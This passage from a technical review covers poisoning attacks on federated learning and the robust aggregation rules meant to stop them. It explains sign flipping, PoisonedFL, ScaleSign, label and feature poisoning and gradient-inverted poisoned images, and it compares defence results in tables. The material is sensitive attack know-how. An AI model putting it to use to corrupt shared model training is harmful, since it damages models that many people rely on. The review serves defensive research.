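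The difficulty is getting the root dataset. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) object in *SpectralKrum* that a server coordinating many phones usually has no labelled data, and that collecting some would undermine the privacy that motivates federated learning. The root dataset must also resemble the clients' data. If a hospital treats mostly rare cases that the root dataset lacks, its honest update may point away from the server's and receive no weight.

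### Honest clients who look like attackers

The floor of $f/(n-2f)$ also shows why heterogeneous data weakens every rule that has no trusted data. Suppose that 20 clients send updates for one weight, 15 of them 0 and five of them 1, and that up to five clients may be attackers. If the 15 are the honest clients, they agree exactly, so any sensible rule outputs 0. But the five who sent 1 may instead be honest clients with unusual data, and five of those who sent 0 may be attackers. The honest mean is then $1/3$, so the squared error is $1/9$. This is half the honest variance of $2/9$, which matches the floor for $f=5$ and $n=20$. A cleverer rule would not help, because it would receive the same 20 updates in both cases.

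Common rules can lose the contribution of unusual clients even when nobody attacks. Suppose that 4 of 10 honest clients have pictures of cats and send updates that raise some weight by 1, while the other six don't need that weight and send 0. The average is 0.4, but the median is 0. Krum, if set to tolerate two attackers, also gives 0 because it picks one of the six identical updates. A trimmed mean that drops two values at each end keeps more of the contribution, giving 0.33. If a rule gives 0 for every weight that matters for cats, the model never learns to recognise them.

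Tripathi and colleagues note that when a model has many weights, honest updates can also split into several groups, one for each kind of data. Krum may then jump between groups from round to round, or select an attacker's update that lies in the middle of them.

Some defenses use past rounds. Honest updates differ partly because of noise from small random batches, and averaging over time can reduce this noise. With momentum, a client sends a running average such as $m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t$ instead of its latest gradient. If the noise is independent from round to round, averaging eventually divides the noise variance by 19. The honest messages move closer together, while messages from a client that reverses them every round still point the wrong way. Momentum does not remove the spread caused by differences between clients' datasets, because those differences persist from round to round.

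The server can also use the previous round as a reference point, as in centered clipping, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed in 2021. As Li, Ngai and Voigt describe it, the server starts from the previous round's aggregate, caps the length of each client's difference from it at $\tau$, and adds the average of the capped differences. If the previous aggregate was 1.0 and $\tau = 1$, the seven updates from the first example give 0.71 after one pass. The known guarantee holds when at most 15% of clients are attackers.

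Tripathi and colleagues' SpectralKrum keeps the last 50 aggregates and finds the directions in which they varied most. It uses Krum's scores to compare new updates along those directions only, where honest updates should lie closer together, and then discards updates with too large a component in any other direction. Attackers who know the main directions can keep their updates within them.

Two other defenses change the messages before the server applies a robust rule. Bucketing, also from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, shuffles the updates into small groups and averages each group. In the cat example, the median is 0 without bucketing. With groups of two, the median of the five group averages is 0.5 in 95% of shuffles. However, one attacker can spoil a whole group. With 20 clients in pairs, five attackers can spoil half of the ten groups, so the median can tolerate only four attackers instead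 of nine.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, from Allouah and colleagues, replaces each update with the average of the $n - f$ updates closest to it, counting itself. In the cat example, again allowing for two attackers, the four cat clients' values become 0.5 and the other six become 0.25, so the median is 0.25. In the first example, which had seven updates, all five honest values become 1.0 and both attackers' values become −1.12, which moves the median from 0.9 to the honest mean of 1.0. Unlike bucketing, mixing leaves the server with $n$ messages, so it does not increase the attackers' share of them.

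### Tests with similar data

Li, Xu and colleagues tested plain sign flipping, not attacks designed to get past a particular aggregation rule, on MNIST data split at random among 20 workers. Plain averaging failed with both 4 and 8 attackers using a multiplier of 4. The model still learned under RSA, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and Krum, though the coordinate-wise median did slightly worse than the others.

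RSA's workers send weights, so its attackers reversed weights, unlike the attackers in tests of the other rules. Suppose the server's weight is 2 and an honest worker would send 1.5. The attacker sends −6 instead, but both values count as votes to lower the server's weight. As long as the server's weight and the honest worker's weight have the same sign, reversal pulls the server's weight towards zero, as it does under averaging. Li, Xu and colleagues also changed $\lambda$ from 0.07 to 0.01 between the tests with 4 and 8 attackers, which a server could not do without knowing the number of attackers.

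The experiments with RSA also covered heterogeneous data, with each pair of workers holding the images of a single digit, but the attackers copied one honest worker's message instead of flipping signs. With 8 attackers, Krum and both medians failed, while RSA came close to the best accuracy possible without the attackers' digits, which was about 60%.

Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) compared many aggregation rules under one attack. The accuracies below come from their CIFAR-10 runs with 50 local steps per round, in which five of the 20 clients trained to increase the loss. Their own rule, clipped clustering, shortens long updates to the median length seen so far, divides the clients into two groups by update direction, and averages the larger group's updates.

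| Rule | Similar data, no attack | Similar data, sign flipping | Heterogeneous data, no attack | Heterogeneous data, sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 80.2% | 10.0% | 63.4% | 10.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.7% | 73.9% | 57.6% | 48.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.8% | 66.5% | 63.0% | 48.0% |
| Krum | 72.0% | 70.4% | 27.1% | 23.3% |
| Geometric median | 72.9% | 10.0% | 28.0% | 10.0% |
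| Centered clipping | 80.0% | 10.0% | 63.4% | 10.0% |
| Clipped clustering | 79.7% | 78.0% | 62.5% | 24.3% |

With similar data, four of the six robust rules kept most of their accuracy. The other two, the geometric median and centered clipping, may have failed more because of the set-up than because of the rules. A close variant of the geometric median reached 71.4% in the same test, and the geometric median reached 95.2% on MNIST. Centered clipping stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the plain average in every column, which suggests that $\tau$ was too large to shorten the updates much. The 25% share of attackers also exceeded the 15% covered by centered clipping's guarantee.

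### Tests with heterogeneous data

In the half of the table covering heterogeneous data, Krum lost four percentage points to the attack, but it had scored only 27.1% without one. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean scored highest under attack, at about 48%, well below the 63.4% that averaging achieved without attackers. Clipped clustering, which had the best result on similar data, fell to 24.3%.

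The number of local steps also matters. With one gradient per round on the same heterogeneous data, the median and the trimmed mean both scored 10% under sign flipping, no better than guessing, and the median did no better without attackers. Li, Ngai and Voigt measured the angles between honest updates and found that single gradients often pointed in opposing directions, even when clients held similar data. After 50 steps on similar data, the directions were almost identical. Taking many local steps therefore makes honest clients easier to tell from attackers, although it also makes sign flipping more harmful to a plain average.

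Tripathi and colleagues spread equally heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data over 100 clients. Ten clients took part in each round, including two attackers who negated their updates without enlarging them. The figures are averages over all training rounds, so they are lower than the final accuracies would be.

| Rule | No attack | Sign flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 57.8% | 52.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7% | 50.9% |
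| SpectralKrum | 44.5% | 49.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2% | 49.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 48.0% | 43.6% |
| Krum | 26.8% | 26.4% |
| DnC-Cluster | 46.5% | 19.7% |

Most rules lost less than seven points of accuracy. The exception was DnC-Cluster, which reduces the updates to a few main directions, sorts them into clusters and averages only the selected ones. Its accuracy fell to chance level early and stayed there. SpectralKrum scored five points higher under attack than without one, which is hard to explain except as variation between runs. Differences of that size between other rules may also mean little.

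Tripathi and colleagues did not include plain averaging, so their results don't show whether the server needed a robust rule. By the threshold formula, plain averaging would keep 60% of the honest step when two of ten clients reverse their updates at a multiplier of 1, and that may be enough for the model to learn.

*FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) provides that baseline for a slightly stronger attack, in which three of ten clients negated their updates while training a small network on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data. By the formula, this attack leaves 40% of the honest step. Final accuracies, with standard deviations over five runs, were as follows.

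| Rule | Accuracy under sign flipping |
|---|---|
| Geometric median | 60.2% ± 6.4 |
| FedTether, fixed setting | 60.0% ± 3.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 55.2% ± 5.5 |
| Average | 55.1% ± 10.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 47.2% ± 1.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 46.9% ± 6.4 |

The plain average did better than two of the robust rules, although its results varied so much between runs that the order is uncertain. Only large random noise reduced averaging to near-random accuracy (9.4%), which contradicts Al-Masri's claim that sign flipping does so. The median and the trimmed mean probably lost more by discarding unusual honest clients than they gained by removing the attackers.

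FedTether tries to avoid that loss by leaving most clients' updates unchanged. The server measures each update's squared distance from the coordinate-wise median and converts it into a score $z$ for how far that distance lies above the typical one. Updates with a score of up to 3 keep their full weight. Above 3, the weight is multiplied by $e^{-2(z-3)}$, so an update with a score of 5 keeps about 2% of it. If no update exceeds 3, the rule is identical to federated averaging. Under sign flipping, FedTether did no better than the much older geometric median. Under a stealthier attack, it reached 68.5%, compared with 60.9% for the geometric median.

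### Close to half

In *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing*, Lari, Arablouei and Werner (2026) tested a share of attackers much closer to half, 40 of 100 clients. The paper is mainly about prediction intervals, but it includes a sign-flipping test on linear regression with 50 weights and synthetic data. The attackers reversed their gradient steps with a multiplier of 1.1, and the server sampled ten clients per round.

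Plain averaging of complete models diverged with 40% attackers, although a multiplier of 1.1 should reverse the average step only when attackers exceed 47.6% of clients. At 40%, the average should still keep 16% of the honest step. Lari and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy. Sampling may contribute, because the ten randomly chosen clients include five or more attackers in about 36% of rounds, which reverses the average step. But the correct steps in the other rounds should outweigh the reversed ones, so sampling alone may not account for the divergence.

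Training remained stable when each client sent only a random 20% of its weights per round and the server averaged those. Lari and colleagues suggest that this limits how much attackers can change at once, though they do not claim a general guarantee against sign flipping. The mean squared error with this method was 0.017, compared with 0.016 for the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, 0.015 for Multi-Krum and 0.034 for Krum, all of which used complete models. None of these rules has a guarantee when attackers make up half or more of the sampled clients, as they did in 36% of rounds. Training still succeeded, presumably because honest clients were in the majority in the other rounds.

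## Small reversals that robust rules let through, 2019–2026

The proofs behind most robust aggregation rules limit how far the server's result can lie from the mean of the honest updates. But training also depends on the result's direction, which can be wrong even when the result is close to that mean. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) exploited this weakness to defeat both the median and Krum. Later attacks need less knowledge, and the most damaging of them does not reverse the honest updates.

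### Close to the honest mean, but uphill

A small step against a vector $a$ lowers the loss only if $a$ has a positive inner product with the true gradient $g$. Suppose a rule guarantees that its output $a$ lies within a distance $D$ of $g$. Then

$$\langle g, a \rangle \ge \|g\|\,(\|g\| - D)$$

The right-hand side is positive only while the gradient is longer than $D$. Like the condition in Krum's proof, this condition fails as the gradient shrinks near a minimum. The guarantee then no longer rules out a step that raises the loss. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta accept the earlier proofs, but argue that a bound on distance is not enough to protect training.

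In their example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for one weight, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which an honest worker sent. It is only 0.2 from the honest mean, while the plain average, −1.14, is 1.24 away. But the median has the wrong sign, so the server moves the weight the wrong way.

The median shifts further when there are more attackers or the honest values are more spread out. If 12 of 25 workers attack in this way, the median becomes the smallest of the 13 honest values. For normally distributed values, the smallest is on average about 1.7 standard deviations below the honest mean, so the median tends to have the wrong sign whenever the true slope is smaller than 1.7 standard deviations. With six attackers, the shift is about 0.4 standard deviations.

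Krum fails for a different reason. It picks the update whose nearest neighbours are closest, and attackers who all send the same vector are at zero distance from each other. They need only a few honest updates nearby to score well, while widely scattered honest updates score badly. In a second example, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers send −0.1. Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, and the lowest score wins. For an attacker, these neighbours are the other two attackers' values and the honest values 0 and 0.02, which give a score of 0.0244. The best honest value, 0, scores 0.0304, so Krum picks −0.1.

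If the attackers had sent −1 instead, each of their updates would have scored 2.04, and Krum would have picked the honest update of 0.14. Krum can therefore accept a small reversal even though it rejects a large one.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta confirmed that both the median and Krum can fail, using CIFAR-10 and 25 workers, with attackers sending the honest mean multiplied by $-\epsilon$. With 12 attackers, the median failed at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and at 10, and training stalled even when the attackers sent only zeros. With 11 attackers, Krum failed at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but did not fail at 10. Plain averaging would have worked better against the smallest reversal, since with 11 attackers at $\epsilon = 0.1$ it still keeps 52% of the honest step.

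These tests are close to the worst case, because nearly half the workers attacked and they knew every honest gradient.

### Shifts that fit inside the honest spread

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, dropped the assumption that attackers see everyone's data. Their attackers first train honestly and compare results among themselves. If all workers hold similar data, this gives a fair estimate of the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values for each weight $j$. Every attacker then sends

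$$\mu_j + z\sigma_j$$

with $z$ between 1 and 1.5 in the main tests. A shift of one standard deviation is unremarkable for a single weight, since about a third of normally distributed honest values lie at least that far from the mean. But the attackers shift every weight at once, in every round. The shift can also reverse an update outright. If honest workers would lower a weight by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the attackers' version raises it by 0.3.

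Krum offers little protection because honest updates are far apart. For a given weight, the squared difference between two honest values averages $2\sigma_j^2$, as does the squared difference between an honest value and a value one standard deviation from the mean. The attackers' vector is therefore no further from honest updates, on average, than they are from one another. The attackers also all send the same vector, so each copy has neighbours at zero distance.

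Baruch and colleagues tested a shift of one standard deviation on CIFAR-10, with about 20% of 51 workers attacking. Accuracy was 59.6% without an attack and fell by 28% under plain averaging, 45% under a trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan (which selects updates with Krum and then trims them) and 66% under Krum. These must be relative losses, so the model trained with averaging ended near 43% accuracy and the one trained with Krum near 20%. Averaging did best because the honest workers diluted the shift to about a fifth of a standard deviation.

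Attackers can also use this room for small changes to hide a backdoor. In another CIFAR-10 test, images with a bright square in one corner received the attackers' chosen label 81% to 95% of the time under the three robust rules, but only 7% of the time under averaging. With larger changes on MNIST, however, the backdoor worked every time under averaging.

### Attacks built for a particular rule

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, made reversal of the server's step an explicit objective. For each weight, the attacker works out whether the model's value would rise ($s_j = 1$) or fall ($s_j = -1$) without an attack. The attacker then looks for messages that maximise

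$$\sum_j s_j\,(w_j - w'_j)$$

where $w$ is the server's new model without the attack and $w'$ the new model with it. A sign-flipping client just reverses its own message, whatever rule the server uses. Here the attacker works backwards from the rule's output, so each rule needs its own solution. Against the median and the trimmed mean, the attackers' values lie just beyond the honest range on the wrong side, much as in the five-value example. Against Krum, the attackers send nearly identical vectors that support one another.

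Fang and colleagues tested 100 clients with moderately heterogeneous data, 20 of them attackers who knew the aggregation rule. Attackers with "full" knowledge also saw every honest client's model, while those with "partial" knowledge estimated the honest models from their own. The test errors below are for a neural network on MNIST.

| Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Fang attack, partial knowledge | Fang attack, full knowledge |
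|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Full knowledge barely helped the attacker against Krum but helped more against the trimmed mean. Fang and colleagues also tested a server that discards updates that raise the loss on its own validation data. This defense worked well against the attack built for the trimmed mean but not against the one built for Krum.

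### A direction that stays fixed

An attacker who pushes against the honest updates has to change direction whenever they do. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, measured how often this happens on MNIST with trimmed-mean aggregation on the server. For roughly the first 1,000 rounds of the Fang attack, the attackers reversed their push on about 10% of the weights from one round to the next, and the model's error was high. Later they reversed it on more than 40%, often undoing their earlier changes, and the model recovered.

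In Xie, Fang and Gong's PoisonedFL attack, the attacker picks a random direction for each weight, up or down, at the start and keeps to it throughout training. If no other updates counteracted them, 6,000 equal steps in a fixed direction would move a weight 6,000 steps, while 6,000 steps with random signs would typically move it only about 77. The attacker estimates the typical size of honest updates from successive versions of the global model, and shrinks its own updates if the defence seems to be removing them. The attack requires no honest client's data or updates and no knowledge of the defence, so the attackers can be fake clients, such as simulated phones.

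The main experiments had 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, with a tenth of all clients taking part in each round. Besides familiar rules, they covered four other defences:

- Norm Bound caps the length of each update.
- FLAME groups clients by the direction of their models and removes suspicious groups.
- FLCert trains separate models on ten groups of clients and lets them vote on each prediction.
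- FLDetector removes clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round.

The table shows test error rates on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 90%. The attackers in the Fang and A Little Is Enough columns saw all honest updates.

| Defence | No attack | A Little Is Enough | Fang attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average) | 34.2% | 34.9% | 72.1% | 90.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 34.8% | 34.6% | 44.4% | 90.0% |
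| Coordinate-wise median | 34.5% | 34.3% | 52.0% | 90.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7% | 35.2% | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| Norm Bound | 35.0% | 36.0% | 58.0% | 90.0% |
| FLTrust | 34.8% | 34.2% | 33.4% | 88.8% |
| FLAME | 37.5% | 35.4% | 37.9% | 80.1% |
| FLCert | 37.9% | 40.0% | 37.8% | 90.0% |
| FLDetector | 34.5% | 37.8% | 34.5% | 90.0% |

On MNIST, PoisonedFL raised the error rates of the eight defended systems from 2–5% to 75–90%. The best defence result was FLAME's on a dataset of shopping records, where the error rate rose from 12.3% to 28.1%. On CIFAR-10, 60 fake clients were enough to break every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

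A Little Is Enough did far less damage here than in the tests by Baruch and colleagues. The attackers shifted each weight by only 0.74 standard deviations and made up a smaller share of the clients, which may explain much of the difference.

Researchers have continued to design attacks with different requirements. *XFED* (2026), for example, presents an attack on robust rules in which the malicious clients do not collude.

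### Defences that examine signs

Shifting every weight slightly barely changes an update's length but changes the signs of many entries. In SignGuard, a defence from 2021, the server therefore compares the shares of positive and negative entries in each update, along with other measures such as length, and filters out updates that look unusual. Suppose half the entries in a typical honest update are positive. If attackers add a standard deviation to every entry, those slightly below zero become positive, and the positive share rises well above half.

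Sign counts are less useful against plain sign flipping, which only swaps the shares of positive and negative values. If honest updates are half positive and half negative, flipping leaves the counts unchanged, and the server has to rely on its other measures.

Yang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced model poisoning attack and multi-strategy defense in federated learning*, designed the ScaleSign attack to get past SignGuard. It adjusts the signs of malicious updates so that their sign counts resemble those of honest updates, and raises their cosine similarity to other updates. Its success rate against SignGuard reached 98.23%. They also proposed a defence, MSGuard, which combines sign counts with cosine similarity and spectral analysis, a way of finding the main directions in which updates differ. Under ScaleSign, MSGuard's accuracy was up to 41.78% better than SignGuard's. But Yang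 and colleagues designed MSGuard with ScaleSign in mind, so this result is weak evidence of how it would perform against new attacks.

In *FedSECA* (2024), Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues use signs to decide the direction of each weight separately. The server works in three steps:

1. It checks, for every pair of clients, whether their updates have the same sign on most weights. A client's voting weight is the number of clients it agrees with, minus the number it disagrees with, divided by the total. If the result is negative, the client gets no vote.
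2. It holds a weighted vote on the sign of every entry.
3. It shortens long updates, caps large entries and keeps only the largest 10% of each client's entries. It then averages the remaining entries that have the winning sign.

Suppose three honest clients agree and two attackers flip their signs. Each honest client agrees with three clients, counting itself, and disagrees with two, so its voting weight is 0.2. Each attacker's result is −0.2, so it has no vote.

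Benjamin and colleagues tested this set-up, with two attackers among five clients, on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data. The attackers knew the defence and all the honest clients' updates. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and account for unequal class sizes. "Inner product" is the attack by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta.

| Rule | No attack | Inner product | A Little Is Enough | Fang attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
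| Average | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Krum | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Geometric median | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Centered clipping | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| FLDetector | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| FedSECA | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

FedSECA scored at least 0.72 under each of seven attacks, while each of the ten other robust rules fell to 0.02 under at least one. It also remained stable on similar data when 31 of 64 clients attacked.

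This protection reduces accuracy when nobody attacks. On skin images from several hospitals, FedSECA scored 0.51, compared with 0.77 for averaging. FedSECA is also slow because it compares every pair of clients. With 256 clients, combining one round of updates took more than two hours on an ordinary processor, while averaging took 12 seconds. That restricts the method to small groups of organisations, whereas the main PoisonedFL tests had more than a thousand clients. Benjamin and colleagues did not test FedSECA against PoisonedFL. *EnCAgg* (2026) instead uses clusters of updates to defend against attacks that change during training.

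### What a sign-flipping test can show

Plain sign flipping is a useful minimum test. Any client can do it without special knowledge, so a server that fails against it is vulnerable even to crude attackers. The test can also reveal a badly configured defence, as it probably did with centered clipping in the tests by Li, Ngai and Voigt.

Passing a sign-flipping test is much weaker evidence about a rule than failing one. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta point out that Krum passed an early version because Blanchard and colleagues multiplied the reversed vector by a large number, and Krum is good at discarding distant vectors. The median passed a test with flipped labels, which probably put the attackers' values on both sides of the honest ones. Neither test included the reversals that the tested rule handles worst.

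A defence can also stop sign-flipping for a reason that does not apply to other attacks. FLTrust gives zero weight to any update whose cosine similarity with the server's own update is negative, so it should stop a plain reversal almost completely. PoisonedFL uses a random direction that is nearly perpendicular to the server's update, so the cosine similarity can be slightly positive and the malicious update can receive some weight. On the shopping data, FLTrust gave malicious updates an average weight of 0.008 and honest ones 0.007.

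Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *FedGuard* that most defences suit only particular types of attack, and the FedSECA experiments partly support this. When Benjamin and colleagues gave every client an equal vote, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.02 under the inner-product attack but stayed at 0.72 under A Little Is Enough. When they kept the small entries instead, the score was 0.87 without an attack and 0.83 under the inner-product attack, but only 0.02 under A Little Is Enough.

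Sign-flipping tests cannot reliably rank defences. Plain averaging usually does worst when the reversed updates are large, but it kept more accuracy than any of the robust rules when Baruch and colleagues tested small shifts.

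## Corrupted labels and features as a route to reversed gradients, 2020–2026

An attacker that can alter only its training data has less freedom than one that writes its own updates, because its updates must still come from the ordinary training procedure. Such attacks are easy to carry out. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of hostile users who mark spam as legitimate in the email that an organisation uses to train its spam filter. The attacks are also hard to prove because, as Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, an attacker can hand over its whole dataset and show that it did every computation correctly.

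Tolpegin and colleagues studied label flipping in federated learning in 2020. Their malicious clients, between 2% and 50% of the total, relabelled images of one class as another, such as aeroplanes as birds, according to the summary in *Federated Learning Under Attack* (Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues, 2024). The global model then mistook aeroplanes for birds more often. Sign flipping is a broader attack because it works against everything the model is learning, rather than targeting a single class. A short calculation shows how closely false labels can approximate sign flipping.

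### One flipped label

Logistic regression is a simple model for two classes, written here as $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. It computes a score $w \cdot x$ for each record and predicts the class that matches the score's sign. The margin $m = y(w \cdot x)$ is positive when the prediction is right. The loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, and its gradient is

$$g = -\frac{y\,x}{1 + e^{m}}$$

Flipping the label changes $y$ to $-y$ and therefore $m$ to $-m$, so the gradient becomes

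$$g' = \frac{y\,x}{1 + e^{-m}} = -e^{m} g$$

Flipping one record's label has the same effect as reversing the sign of its gradient and multiplying it by $s = e^m$. This multiplier depends on how well the model already classifies the record, so the attacker does not choose it.

| Margin $m$ | Length of honest gradient | Length after flipping | Factor $-e^m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (wrong) | 0.88 times $\lVert x \rVert$ | 0.12 times $\lVert x \rVert$ | −0.14 |
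| 0 (undecided) | 0.50 times $\lVert x \rVert$ | 0.50 times $\lVert x \rVert$ | −1 |
| 2 (right) | 0.12 times $\lVert x \rVert$ | 0.88 times $\lVert x \rVert$ | −7.39 |

The lengths of the honest and flipped gradients always add up to $\lVert x \rVert$, the length of the feature vector, so neither can exceed it. At a margin of 10, the multiplier is about 22,000 because the honest gradient has almost vanished. A sign-flipping client that picks its own multiplier can exceed this limit.

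Sign flipping also grows stronger as it damages the model, whereas label flipping grows weaker. A sign-flipping client reverses the honest gradient, which is largest when the model is wrong. A flipped label produces its largest gradient when the model is right and almost none once the model is wrong.

This makes label flipping self-limiting. Suppose that all clients hold copies of one record and a share $p$ of them flip its label. The honest and false gradients balance when

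$$\frac{1-p}{1+e^{m}} = \frac{p}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

When 20% of clients flip their labels, the margin settles at 1.39 and the model gives the correct label a probability of 80%. The model becomes less confident, but its prediction stays correct until half the clients flip their labels. Sign flipping with $s = 4$ stops learning when only 20% of clients are attackers, and a larger multiplier reverses it.

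With more than two classes, a flipped label no longer reverses the gradient at all. Softmax regression, the version of this model for $K$ classes, raises the score of the labelled class and lowers the others. If the model starts out giving every class the same probability, the cosine between a record's honest gradient and its gradient under a wrong label is

$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With two classes, the cosine between the false gradient and the honest one is −1, an exact reversal. With ten classes it is −0.11, so the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. Most image experiments use ten classes, so label flipping is a weaker attack in them than it is with two classes.

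Altering features can give the attacker more control over the gradient than altering labels. In logistic regression without a constant term, replacing $x$ with $-x$ and keeping the label produces the same gradient as flipping the label. Replacing it with $-100x$ produces a gradient up to 100 times as long as $x$. The attacker can therefore again choose how much to scale the gradient, unless someone checks that the features lie in a plausible range. Pixel values, for example, normally run from 0 to 255, so such a check would reject negative ones.

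### When false data can match any steady attack

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an attacker who controls only its data can do as much harm as one who sends false gradients. Their setting is personalised federated learning, in which each user $n$ keeps a local model $\theta_n$ and all users share a global model $\rho$. Training minimises

$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, \mathcal{D}_n) + \lambda \sum_n \lVert \rho - \theta_n \rVert^2$$

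The first term fits each local model to that user's data $\mathcal{D}_n$, and the second draws the local and global models together by penalizing the squared distance between them. The theorem also allows some other penalties. It requires convex losses, a constant learning rate and a property called local PAC* learning: any user who supplies enough data consistent with some model will end up with roughly that model locally.

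The theorem says that a user can steer the global model to a given target with false gradients that settle down over time if and only if some dataset would bring the model as close to that target as desired. The proof goes from gradients to data in two steps:

1. If the false gradients settle at a fixed value, the attacker could get the same result by reporting one fixed local model in every round.
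2. The attacker can make that local model the outcome of honest training by labelling many inputs as the model would label them.

Suppose ten honest users have data that all point to a weight of 1, and an attacker wants the global weight to be −1. With the squared penalty, the global weight is the average of the eleven local weights, so the attacker needs a local weight of −21. It can get this weight by supplying enough records labelled by a model whose weight is −21.

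Farhadkhani and colleagues sum the loss over a user's records instead of averaging it, so the attacker gets its large multiplier by supplying more records, and the ceiling on a single record's gradient still holds. Extra records would not strengthen the attack in a system that averages each client's gradient over its records and gives every client the same weight.

In linear regression the attacker needs only one record, but its features must grow in proportion to the number of users $N$, and its label in proportion to $N^2$. Basic outlier detection could catch such an extreme record, although the attacker could spread the same effect over roughly $N^2$ records of ordinary size.

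For classification, Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with ten honest users holding 60,000 images in total. The attacker wanted a model that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and so on, with 9 read as 0. Each round, it first inferred the other users' combined gradient from the last change in the global model, then sent the gradient that would move the model to the target if the others sent the same gradients again. It then converted the result into data, using images close to the boundaries between classes because their labels give the most information about where those boundaries lie. These images, 2,000 in all, were enough to make the model relabel the digits completely.

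Those images contained pixel values outside the valid range. A version of the attack restricted to valid values worked equally well but needed far more images. The gradient attack failed when the penalty used the plain distance $\lVert \rho - \theta_n \rVert$ instead of its square, because the plain distance limits each user's influence on the global model to a fixed maximum.

The theorem does not cover attacks that never settle, such as sign flipping strong enough to make the model diverge. It also does not cover deep neural networks, because swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the predictions, so data cannot determine a single set of weights. The theory still covers the last layer of a network if all earlier layers are fixed and the attacker can produce inputs with the required internal representation.

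### Images made to order

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested experimentally what the theorem leaves open for deep networks. They borrowed a technique from privacy attacks, which reconstruct private training images by searching for images that produce an observed gradient. The attacker instead starts with a malicious gradient and searches for images that produce a similar one. Such images may not exist, because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than most networks have weights.

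The attacker in these experiments knows the model's current weights and has its own sample of similar data, but does not see the honest records in each batch. It builds new poisoned images at every training step, which ordinary data poisoning does not allow. A client in federated learning also sees the current weights each round, but if it can rebuild its data at every step, it could usually send a false gradient directly. Poisoning the data therefore matters mainly where someone else computes or checks the gradients.

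Bouaziz and colleagues imitated two attacks relevant to gradient reversal. The first, "gradient ascent", tries to make the average of all gradients point against the honest average. The second, A Little Is Enough, shifts each gradient entry by a multiple of that entry's standard deviation among honest gradients. When sent directly as gradients in just 1% of the messages, both attacks reduced a small image classifier to chance accuracy under plain averaging.

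At 1%, images that imitated gradient ascent slowed training slightly at most, but images that imitated A Little Is Enough made three of four runs diverge, even though every pixel value was valid. This is probably because the two attacks need gradients of different lengths. To reverse an average with 1% of the messages, each false gradient must be at least 99 times as long as the honest mean and point the opposite way. A Little Is Enough pushes in directions in which honest gradients already vary, which real images may reproduce more easily.

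The same difference appeared when the server used Multi-Krum, set to tolerate 10% attackers. With 5% of the images poisoned, Multi-Krum accepted 91% of the poisoned images that imitated the A Little Is Enough attack, but only 0.02% of those that imitated gradient ascent. The accepted images drastically reduced accuracy.

The data attack did much less damage when models were trained with Adam, a method that rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients. When 20% of the images imitated gradient ascent, the best validation accuracy fell from 67.1% to 61.2%, though training took 34 epochs (passes through the data) to reach its best result instead of 4. Sending false gradients directly still reduced accuracy with Adam to chance at a contamination level of 1%. The data attack also weakened when the poisoned images had to stay close to real ones, and early stopping limited the damage.

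Corrupted data can ruin a neural network, but the successful attack shifted gradients only slightly, keeping them within the normal variation among honest gradients. When the sign-flipping attack was converted into images, the gradient reversal was lost.

### Why a plain average can do better

If label flipping has a ceiling, a server may not need protection from arbitrarily large updates. Peng and colleagues turn this into a case for plain averaging. They use three quantities:

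- $\delta$ is the share of clients with poisoned labels.
- $\xi$ is the largest distance between one honest client's gradient and the honest average, and so measures how heterogeneous the data is.
- $A$ is the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest average.

A Byzantine client can make $A$ as large as it likes. For softmax regression with non-negative features, such as pixel values, Peng and colleagues prove that a client with false labels cannot push $A$ beyond

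$$2\sqrt{K}\,\max_k \lVert \bar{x}_k \rVert$$

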